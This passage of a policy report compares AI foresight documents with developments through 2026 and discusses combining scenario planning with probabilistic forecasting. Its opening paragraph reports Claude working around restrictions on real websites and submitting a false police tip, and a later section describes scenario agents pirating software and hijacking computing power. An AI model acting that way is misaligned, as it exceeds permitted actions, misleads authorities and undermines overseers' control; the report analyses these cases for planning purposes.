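AI agents also acted outside their instructions on real systems. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about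 unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Job losses are the least settled development on the list. GO-Science found in June 2026 that hiring had slowed more sharply for entry-level jobs and for jobs more exposed to AI, but that there was limited robust evidence that AI was the cause. The evidence so far therefore only partly supports earlier warnings of mass unemployment.

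The table gives the results. The entries for the two older documents refer to the passages that present their view of AI and automation.

| Development | *Global Strategic Trends* (2018) | National Intelligence Council (2021) | GO-Science (2023) | GO-Science (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent general language models | Absent from its summary of AI | Absent from its section on AI | Already existed | Already existed |
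| Agents doing day-long tasks | Only that machines will learn to plan | Absent from its section on AI | Named, central to two scenarios, late 2020s | Already existed for software |
| AI proving major theorems | Absent from its summary of AI | Absent from its section on AI | Absent from all five scenarios | Expert-level mathematics named from the middle path up, by 2030; no theorems |
| Agents acting outside instructions | Only "unintended consequences" of automation | Only "unexpected outcomes" | Named, central to one scenario, late 2020s | Named, prominent in three scenarios, by 2030 |
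| Job losses | Named, heavy weight, one rough date | Named, with a paragraph of its own, by 2040 | Named, central to one scenario, by 2030 | Named, scored in every scenario, by 2030 |

### Two outlooks from before ChatGPT

The defence outlook, begun in 2016, drew on more than 70 pieces of commissioned research from 42 institutions, and its findings were tested with partners in over 40 countries. A House of Commons briefing paper had counted earlier editions among the main contributions to the UK's 2015 security strategy.

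The document made AI one of its 16 focus areas. It predicted that machines would learn to perceive, reason, solve problems and plan, which might challenge traditional notions of work and "maybe even human purpose". It advised the government to develop a technical, legal and ethical framework for AI with its allies. An official who had followed that advice in 2018 would have been better prepared for 2023, even without knowing what form the technology would take.

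Nothing in the summary suggests a single system that drafts letters, writes code and answers legal questions on request. This may be partly because the authors looked for the subjects with the most publications since the previous edition in 2014, a method that favours established subjects. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, after the authors had begun to settle the scope.

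The National Intelligence Council, which advises the US government on long-term questions, had a better chance of noticing language models, because OpenAI's GPT-3 had been public for months when the council published its report in 2021. Yet the council's examples in a chart of AI's progress from 1970 to 2060 were aircraft autopilots, antilock brakes, spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. All were "narrow" AI, systems that perform one specific task. The chart also showed artificial general intelligence beyond these, with a note that its emergence and capability were unclear.

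The council divided AI into single-purpose tools and human-level minds, and ChatGPT fits neither category well. It handles thousands of tasks, but in 2022 it did not match people at most of them. The chart had no place for a general but uneven system, the kind that turned out to matter first, so a scanner who had noticed GPT-3 would have had trouble placing it.

The council expected AI to disrupt the global labour force, creating some fields of work and eliminating others, and recommended retraining. It also expected "new employment disruptions" to help shape relations within and between states, as quoted in Inside Defense's *New intel report sees 'global trends' impacting potential conflicts*. The British report expressed concern that automation would happen faster than earlier transitions and lead to violent protests, in a passage quoted in City Security Magazine's *Global Strategic Trends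 for security*.

The British outlook also includes a rare numerical forecast, that 30 per cent of jobs in investment and retail banking were likely to be automated "in the next few years". Eight years later, the slower hiring that GO-Science describes falls far short of nearly a third of an industry's jobs disappearing, so on the plainest reading the forecast was wrong. But "automated" could also mean that software would take over much of the work while the employees stayed, and a bank planning its staffing in 2018 would have needed to know which meaning was intended.

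### What GO-Science expected to happen in 2025

GO-Science's 2023 scenarios make a better test, because each came with a short list of turning points for 2025. GO-Science chose these events in advance, so nobody could have picked them afterwards to make the scenarios look good or bad. The table compares one turning point from each scenario with the historical record.

| Scenario | Turning point written for 2025 | What happened |
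|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips | No such disruption; the leading clusters of AI chips kept growing |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data-centre shortages push developers towards narrow systems | General-purpose systems stayed at the centre of development |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states market cheap, capable AI worldwide | Happened: DeepSeek, a Chinese firm, released a cheaply trained model in January, and China took the lead in open-weight AI |
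| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | An architectural breakthrough ends doubts about further progress | Partly: developers trained models to reason before answering, but kept the transformer |
| AI Disappoints | Investors pull out, causing a brief financial crisis | The reverse: outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |

One turning point clearly happened and another partly did. That is a respectable result, because GO-Science wrote the scenarios as alternatives, so they could not all come true. The last entry is the most useful. By the end of 2025, the path to the AI Disappoints scenario had failed its first check, and an official who had kept the list would have known to stop using that scenario as the cautious case.

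The capabilities described in AI Disappoints were out of date almost as quickly. The scenario had AI still struggling with multi-step tasks in 2030, but by 2026 METR's 12-hour figure contradicted this, at least for software. Some of the evidence available in 2023 had made a slow path look reasonable, though it proved a poor guide to the next two years. AutoGPT, an early agent, often got stuck in loops, and visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen for three months in a row.

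GO-Science did much better on agents that exceed their instructions. In its scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, set in the late 2020s, agents pirate software and hijack other people's data and computing power because they put their goal ahead of avoiding collateral damage. This is close to what Anthropic reported in 2026, when Claude got around restrictions that stood between it and its task. The scenario was wrong about the source, because its agents belong to open-source developers while large companies track problems closely. The incidents Anthropic described came from a large company's own tests and internal work.

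The same scenarios include nothing like the proofs. Their scientific breakthroughs include vaccines and materials for storing energy, but none are in mathematics. In the introduction to its 2023 report, GO-Science described the best models' mathematical ability as limited. A later chapter gave the ability to add, subtract and multiply as its example of a skill that had emerged as models grew.

### Did the proofs overtake the slowest path of June 2026?

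Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe the least capable AI that GO-Science's June 2026 scenarios treat as plausible in 2030. Progress in both slows only after 2028, so this minimum already allows for about two more years of rapid improvement. If real systems exceeded any part of it in 2026, GO-Science set that part too low.

On the slowest path, AI outperforms experts in "verifiable" fields, where a computer can check the answer, such as software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. On the middle path, it far outperforms them in software engineering, cybersecurity and mathematics. Mathematics is not listed for the slowest path, which suggests that GO-Science did not expect AI to beat mathematicians if progress slowed. AI on the slowest path also remains limited at producing novel insights. Under GO-Science's definition of the lowest score, AI supports scientific discoveries but cannot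 drive breakthroughs on its own.

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution 85 days after GO-Science released the scenarios. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 73 days later, within six months of the scenarios' release. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the proof must contain ideas that none of them had found or managed to combine.

GO-Science can reasonably argue that its slowest path does not rule out superhuman mathematics. The fields on that path follow the words "such as", so they are examples, and the glossary counts "certain parts of mathematics" as verifiable, along with coding and games such as chess. GO-Science had also warned that progress in mathematics and coding might not carry over to harder-to-check work such as forming hypotheses or designing experiments. On this view, the proofs came in an area where its evidence suggested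 that AI would advance first.

Proofs are easy to check, which explains much of AI's success with them. During training, a program can automatically reward every correct proof, millions of times. During a search, thousands of agents can discard failed attempts without a person reading them. No program can check a negotiating strategy or a hospital reform this way, so success with proofs is weak evidence that AI is about to become good at those.

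But a checker only shows whether a step is right, not which step to try. If a proof needs 100 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, there are 10 to the power of 100 possible sequences, far more than any number of agents could test. Finding the proof takes a good sense of which few are promising, which mathematicians would normally call insight. Easy checking helps explain how AI acquired this sense, but that is no reason to call it something else.

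The other defence is that people guided some of the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Credit for the Navier–Stokes method is also disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen.

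The Riemann proof does not refute the claim that AI cannot drive breakthroughs on its own, because Alpöge chose the direction. The Navier–Stokes result may refute it, depending on where the method came from. Human guidance is a weaker defence of the claim about novel insight, because an assistant that overtakes an expert on the hardest part of a famous problem is contributing ideas as well as labour.

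The proofs therefore made part of the floor out of date. Mathematics now belongs among the fields where AI outperforms experts even if progress slows, and AI is no longer clearly limited at novel insight where a computer can check the answer. The rest of the description may well hold, including AI's weakness at open-ended tasks, strategic thinking and retaining new skills after release. GO-Science could correct the text in two sentences by adding mathematics to the list and treating insight that a computer can check as a separate category.

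The minimum for task length may need the same correction. On the slowest path, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. If METR's 12-hour figure kept doubling every seven months, it reached 24 hours, or three working days, in September 2026. METR's figure is the task length at which AI succeeds about half the time, and GO-Science may have meant more reliable performance. Even so, the margin is small for a minimum meant to hold until 2030.

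Correcting Slow Burn matters because departments use the slowest scenario as their cautious case. A research council that used Slow Burn to decide how many mathematicians to train would be assuming weaker AI in 2030 than already existed in November 2026. GO-Science could avoid this by including whatever AI has already done in every scenario.

### Forecasters made similar mistakes

Forecasters also underestimated AI in mathematics, from the Olympiad to the Millennium Prize problems, but their errors are easier to measure because they gave probabilities. GO-Science gave none and never called such a proof unlikely, so the most anyone can establish is that its minimum for 2030 was partly out of date by November 2026.

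The errors were not all in the same direction. *AI 2027* predicted more progress in 2025 than occurred, according to its self-assessment. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment by 2026, while the defence outlook had expected rapid automation in banking.

One likely reason for the difference is that a proof counts as soon as a computer has checked it, whereas a job disappears only after a firm has bought a system, changed its procedures and accepted the legal risk. GO-Science cites evidence from Anthropic that people use AI for only a fraction of what it could feasibly do. Planners who predict economic change directly from AI's abilities will therefore tend to expect it too early, while those who judge AI's abilities by slow economic change may underestimate them.

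### Hindsight and vague wording

Anyone who writes the list of developments in December 2026 already knows what happened, and the proofs are on it partly because they are weeks old and remarkable. A different list would have changed the results. The National Intelligence Council's few pages on AI include mass surveillance, deepfakes and AI in weapons, so the council would have looked far-sighted if the list had consisted of those three.

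The defence authors also had to look further ahead. They wrote eight years before the events of 2026, while GO-Science wrote its latest set only a few months before them. GO-Science therefore gets no credit for including language models, which were already widely known. The older authors did not claim that anything would happen by 2026, so they may have left out a development because they thought it too far off to discuss.

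Some forecasts were worded too vaguely for events to prove them wrong. The council wrote that AI would transform almost all industries, which no event before 2040 could disprove. The defence document stated that China's economy "could overtake" America's at market prices by 2020. It did not, but the word "could" means the forecast was not wrong. The document gave no probabilities, on the grounds that they would be simplistic and probably misleading. The introduction to the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* similarly describes its goal as preparing readers for a range of possible futures, not predicting one.

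This kind of check can therefore show what the documents covered, but not how accurate they were. Wide coverage is also easy to achieve, since five contrasting scenarios will mention more developments than one outlook. Recording how much weight a document gives each development partly corrects for this. For example, job losses have a score in all five of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, so a reader can hardly miss them, whereas superhuman mathematics is a single word in a list.

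A fairer check of the 2026 set would start now. At the end of each year, GO-Science could ask people who have not read the set to list the ten most important developments in AI. Others could then look for those developments in the scenarios, which would remove most of the hindsight. The 2023 list of turning points was an even better tool, but GO-Science dropped it from the new set. The first dated events in the new stories are the slowdown and the fall in AI share prices in 2028, so officials who want to know earlier which path they are on will have to write their own list of turning points.

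## Joining scenarios to probabilities

Adding probabilities to a scenario is difficult for planners because a well-told story changes how likely people think its events are.

A scenario can't be more likely than its least likely step. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The scenario sounds believable because every step is more likely than not, but the probability that all five happen is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. Adding a sixth step of the same kind would make the scenario more detailed but cut its probability to about 12 per cent.

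People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it. They may think a ban on open-weight models fairly unlikely, but give higher odds to a cyberattack on hospitals followed by a ban, because they can picture how the ban would come about. The combination can't be more likely than a ban alone, since a cyberattack is only one of the ways a ban could happen.

### What scenarios do to experts' judgement

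Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies how well experts predict politics, tested scenario exercises for the book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock asked experts to work through many ways Canada might break up and many courses Japan's economy might take. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, as they should, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent.

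Picturing each path in vivid detail made it more believable to the experts, but they did not lower their probabilities for the other paths to compensate. They also raised their probabilities for events that never happened, so their accuracy fell.

A hypothetical example shows how much worse an exercise can make a forecast. An expert starts with a 70 per cent chance that Canada stays whole and gives 15, 10 and 5 per cent to three kinds of break-up. After the exercise, the same expert gives 60, 40, 33 and 25 per cent, which add up to 158 per cent. If Canada stays whole, the sum of the expert's squared errors over the four outcomes rises from about 0.13 to 0.49.

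The exercise most reduced the accuracy of the experts who were usually better forecasters. Tetlock called people who draw on many ideas "foxes" and people who explain everything with one theory "hedgehogs". According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theory, and their scores stayed the same. The foxes took the scenarios seriously and did worse, especially on their own specialities. An organiser who fills an AI workshop with open-minded specialists, as most would, is probably choosing the people whose probability estimates will worsen most.

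A later experiment produced results more favourable to scenarios. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, use decision trees and avoid probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

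The volunteers then forecast political events, 85 of which resolved that year. The table gives the average Brier scores of people who worked alone. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so these figures are twice what they would be on the usual scale.

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
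| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the ways of working, volunteers with scenario training did better than those with no training, and those with probability training did better still, though the differences were small. The warning about totals may explain why these volunteers improved while Tetlock's experts got worse. A scenario workshop can quickly add the same safeguard by having participants total their probabilities.

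Neither study measured whether scenarios improve decisions, because no participant had to choose a policy. There is much less evidence on decisions, and it comes largely from success stories such as Shell's, which lack a comparison company that faced the same oil shock without scenarios. A fair test would give 40 policy teams the same budget problem and have half of them, chosen at random, work through scenarios first. Judges who did not know which teams had used scenarios would then rate the plans.

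### Should planners give odds?

GO-Science left likelihoods out of its AI scenarios because nobody knows the full range of outcomes under deep uncertainty. Probabilities for a list of futures have to add up to 100 per cent, which assumes the list is complete. If a future that nobody imagined has a real chance, at least one of the listed probabilities is too high.

Forecasters answer that planners can't avoid judging probabilities, because every policy is a bet. According to Lawfare, Henry Kissinger, who was running American foreign policy in 1973, described policymaking as "making complicated bets about the future" and wished for estimates of the odds. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* likewise treats every strategy as a prediction.

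A hypothetical ministry can afford only one of two programmes. Better defences for hospital computers are worth £20 million however AI develops. A unit to contain runaway AI agents is worth £50 million if AI progress takes off, and nothing otherwise. On average, the unit is worth £50 million multiplied by the chance of a take-off, which is more than £20 million if that chance is above 40 per cent. A minister who wants the most value on average and chooses the hospitals is acting as if the chance is no higher than 40 per cent, even if nobody has written down a number.

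Forecasters would add that colleagues can challenge a probability only if it is stated. Readers may still form their own estimates when none are given, and the Canadian exercise suggests that those will be too high.

The best reply comes from RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes. According to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006), they ask which actions today will serve people's long-term interests across many possible futures, because they consider the question "What will the future bring?" unanswerable. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) applies the approach to security policy. In the invented ministry, one expert might put the chance of a take-off at 5 per cent and another at 35, but both should choose the hospitals, so the ministry doesn't need to settle their dispute.

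That works only while the estimates stay on the same side of the threshold. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, agree that the best policies suit every scenario, but note that "robustness comes at a cost". If AI progress takes off, the ministry that chose the hospitals will have given up £30 million. Preparing for a specific scenario makes more sense as that scenario becomes more probable.

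Sceptics can also doubt that forecasters can give useful probabilities for distant events. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell faster as the time range lengthened on subjects where experts had no advantage even at short range. AI specialists had some advantage in the 2022 tournament, but on the AI questions that have resolved they did worse than someone who always answered 50 per cent.

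The forecasters have the better case for attaching probabilities to scenarios whenever a budget forces a choice and credible estimates fall on both sides of the probability at which that choice would change. Where all the estimates fall on the same side, GO-Science's decision not to give probabilities makes no difference to the choice. Each department has its own programmes and its own threshold, so departments are better placed than GO-Science to judge whether they need probabilities.

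### Breaking a scenario into questions

In October 2020 Tetlock and Peter Scoblic proposed a way to join the two methods in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which New America's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) introduces. Forecasters do poorly on events many years away and can't score a phrase such as "Chinese dominance". But they can answer a cluster of precise questions about the next year or two whose answers would differ between scenarios. If most forecasts in a cluster move in the same direction, planners have reason to revise their view of the scenario.

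Page, Aiken and Murdick tried a simplified version that month at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their crowd-forecasting project, Foretell, had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students.

The three scenarios combine two uncertainties about 2025: whether tension between the United States and China would rise, and whether the American AI industry would boom. A fourth combination, falling tension and a declining industry, was dropped as unlikely after experts were consulted. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", both tension and the industry grow. In "Virtually Integrated", the industry grows while tension eases. In "Domestic & Securitized", tension rises, the industry declines, and AI firms depend more on defence money.

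The team then worked through these steps:

1. They broke each scenario down into predictors, the trends that would lead to it, such as rising tension with China.
2. They chose measurable quantities for each predictor. For tension, these were trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American public opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.
3. They extended each quantity's past trend and asked the crowd to forecast its future value.
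4. They subtracted the trend from the crowd's forecast and divided by the width of the trend's confidence interval, so that a surprise counted for more when a quantity was usually steady.
5. They averaged these "trend departures" for each predictor.

The crowd forecast that trade with China in 2021 would be $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the trend. Dividing that gap by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9. The other three measures of tension scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.6 across all four. In the table, "for" means the crowd's forecast pointed towards a scenario and "against" means it pointed away.

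| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising tension with China | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
| More defence spending on AI research | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
| More commercial spending on AI research | 0.2 | Against | For | For |
| More skilled migration | −0.3 | For | Against | – |
| More remote technology work | 5.2 | Against | For | – |

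Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely. They chose not to average across predictors because they thought that, with so few, averaging would magnify errors. An average would have put Virtually Integrated first at about 0.9, ahead of Tense Economic-Security Balance at 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized at −0.9. That lead comes entirely from a jump in remote software jobs, which the pandemic probably caused. They were right not to average, but as a result they ranked the scenarios largely by judgement, which the numbers were meant to constrain.

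Their ranking held up fairly well, as tension with China rose by 2025 and the AI industry boomed. But the crowd's trade forecast was far too low. American trade in goods with China exceeded $650 billion in 2021, close to the trend of $647 billion. Trade and hostility grew together, so trade was a poor measure of tension, and even a perfect forecast of it would have pointed planners towards the wrong scenario.

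From the first 16 questions of this kind to resolve, CSET reported early signs that the crowd could spot departures from trend. In a second trial, CSET broke down the question of how relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley would develop, and used the crowd to narrow disagreements among experts.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a RAND and Metaculus paper by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a fuller version. Analysts break each scenario into drivers and then into signals, turn the signals into questions, and keep the questions whose answers would be most informative. As forecasts change, they feed the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. If the answer to a question contradicts a key assumption, they revise the scenario itself. They also time their briefings to match the client's planning cycle, which matters because officials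 rarely reopen a plan over a changed forecast alone.

### Choosing questions that could change a decision

Planners can write thousands of questions about AI, but most of the answers would not change anyone's mind. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find questions whose answers would. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, and then named reasonably likely events that would greatly change that probability.

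The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which depends on how far a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 2 per cent. One event has a 10 per cent chance of happening. It would raise the estimate to 11 per cent, and its absence would lower it to 1 per cent, so the expected size of the change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. Another event would raise the estimate to 50 per cent but has only one chance in 1,000 of happening, so the expected size of the change is about 0.1 points. The first event therefore makes a much better forecasting question, even though the second is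 more dramatic.

Nine of the 13 interview-based questions scored higher than all ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. One of the best is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have taken certain powers over ordinary people, for example by keeping at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. The best platform question scored 0.3 per cent of the maximum possible value. This one scored 3.6 per cent, so answering even a good question would resolve little of the uncertainty by itself.

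The exact scores mean little because there were only eight forecasters. The experts were also unusually worried about AI, and the superforecasters were unusually sceptical. Most importantly, the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check before 2030 whether they will.

A ministry should apply a stricter test than this. In the invented example, a question that could move the estimated chance of a take-off from 5 to 10 per cent is informative but useless to the ministry, which would choose the hospitals either way. It should pay for questions that could move the estimate across 40 per cent.

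Ministries also want to know what a policy would achieve, so they need conditional questions, which compare the chance of an outcome with and without the policy. The organiser should check that each person's answers fit together. Suppose someone gives a 40 per cent chance that governments will license powerful models, a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe if they do, and a 10 per cent chance if they don't. The overall chance must then be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10, or 8 per cent. If the same person has separately answered 15 per cent, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and the organiser can ask which.

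Governments will either license models or not, so only one of the two conditional forecasts will ever resolve. The ministry wanted to know the difference between the forecasts, and that difference can't be scored. Ministries should therefore treat it as expert opinion about the policy, even when the forecasters have excellent records.

### Triggers for reassessing a plan

A trigger is a signpost tied to a decision. For example, Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

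The software trigger is nearly ready to use. It still needs a source, a success rate and a task length, such as a METR result showing that a model completes 80-hour tasks half the time. If METR's 12-hour figure for February 2026 keeps doubling every seven months, models will reach 80 hours around September 2027, which would leave a government less than a year to decide how it would respond.

The research trigger is much harder to check. AI might write nearly all of a company's code while people still choose every experiment, and analysts could put the automated share of research at 30 or 90 per cent depending on whether they count hours, tasks or results. Only the companies hold the data, and estimates by outsiders would be far less reliable, so Sarma and colleagues want the companies to track automation in standard formats. Until they do, a government that relies on this trigger will probably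 learn from a company's announcement that it has been met.

They also advise basing each kind of action on the evidence relevant to it. Security measures should depend on what AI can do, especially where it helps attackers more than defenders. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and productivity, and investment in innovation should continue regardless of AI timelines. Without this distinction, a labour ministry might expand retraining because a model did well on a software test, years before employers change how they hire.

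A trigger must also specify who declares it met, what happens next and how soon. OpenAI's threshold for cyber ability prompted quick action in August 2026, but the company had to define many of the safeguards afterwards.

### A worked example: one signpost and three paths

A signpost should change planners' odds by an amount that depends on how much more likely it is in one future than in another. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

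Updated odds of a path = (starting odds × chance of the signpost on that path) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all paths)

The rule works only if exactly one item on the list will come true. GO-Science's five scenarios don't meet this condition, because GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of them and perhaps to move from one to another. Its three capability paths come closer. In these paths, by 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks (slowed), matches most people at most of them (continued), or outperforms experts at virtually all of them (taken off).

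The probabilities in this example are invented. A planner starts with equal odds on the three paths. The signpost is that, by the end of 2027, an independent tester reports an AI system that completes multiweek software projects unaided. Forecasters put the chance of this at 10, 60 and 80 per cent on the three paths, in order.

| Path | Starting odds | Chance of the signpost on this path | Product | Odds if it appears | Odds if it doesn't |
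|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | 33.3% | 10% | 3.3% | 7% | 60% |
| Continued | 33.3% | 60% | 20.0% | 40% | 27% |
| Taken off | 33.3% | 80% | 26.7% | 53% | 13% |
| **Total** | 100% | – | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |

If the signpost appears, the probability of a take-off rises from 33 to 53 per cent. That is above the ministry's 40 per cent threshold, so the ministry should then choose the unit for containing runaway agents.

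The ministry could also act before the signpost appears. In the table, the chance of seeing it is 50 per cent. If good news from the laboratories led forecasters to raise that to 80 per cent, the probability of a take-off would be roughly 0.8 × 53 + 0.2 × 13, or 45 per cent, which is already above the threshold for acting. A forecast can therefore bring the decision forward by months compared with a traditional warning list, which prompts action only when an event happens.

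The answer depends heavily on the starting odds, and there is more than one way to make them equal. Two of GO-Science's five scenarios are on the slowed path, two are on the continued path and one is on the path that takes off. A planner who gives each scenario 20 per cent therefore starts with 40, 40 and 20 per cent on the three paths. After the same signpost, the odds become 9, 55 and 36 per cent, and the ministry stays with the hospitals. A planner who starts with equal odds on each path would spend the money differently, even though both planners may think they are being impartial.

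More signposts help only if they bring new information. Suppose a company then announces that AI agents finish its largest software projects, and forecasters give this the same chances as the first signpost: 10, 60 and 80 per cent on the three paths. Because the announcement reflects largely the same advance, the probability of a take-off should stay close to 53 per cent. A planner who treats it as independent evidence would raise the probability to 63 per cent. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by estimating how likely the announcement is on each path once the first signpost has appeared.

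Planners should also give every path a starting probability above zero, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Setting aside a small share for "none of these" partly answers GO-Science's objection that the list may be incomplete. The share doesn't identify the missing future, but it reminds planners to look for one when events fit none of the paths well.

### What governments have done

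No government appears to have published odds for its own AI scenarios and then updated them as signposts appeared. The United States came closest, through Foretell's successors. According to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*, Foretell became part of INFER in January 2022, when a University of Maryland laboratory and the company Cultivate Labs ran INFER to support US government policy decisions. INFER later moved to RAND and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

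That programme has closed. Its archive covers 298 scored questions and 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 forecasters on technology, geopolitics and policy. Researchers can use it to check the crowd's accuracy, but it does not record which decisions the forecasts affected. In 2026 RAND was still making the case to intelligence analysts, in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, that they could add forecasting to scenario planning and their other established methods.

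GO-Science could run a trial at little cost, since it already has the scenarios and departments that use them. It could write a dozen questions that help show which of the three paths is unfolding and ask forecasters to answer them every quarter. Each department would receive the updated odds in confidence and compare them with the probability at which it would change its plans. Keeping the odds private until 2030 would reduce the risk of headlines that treat a probability as an official prediction, as happened with *AI 2027*. Publishing them afterwards would let everyone see how accurate they were.
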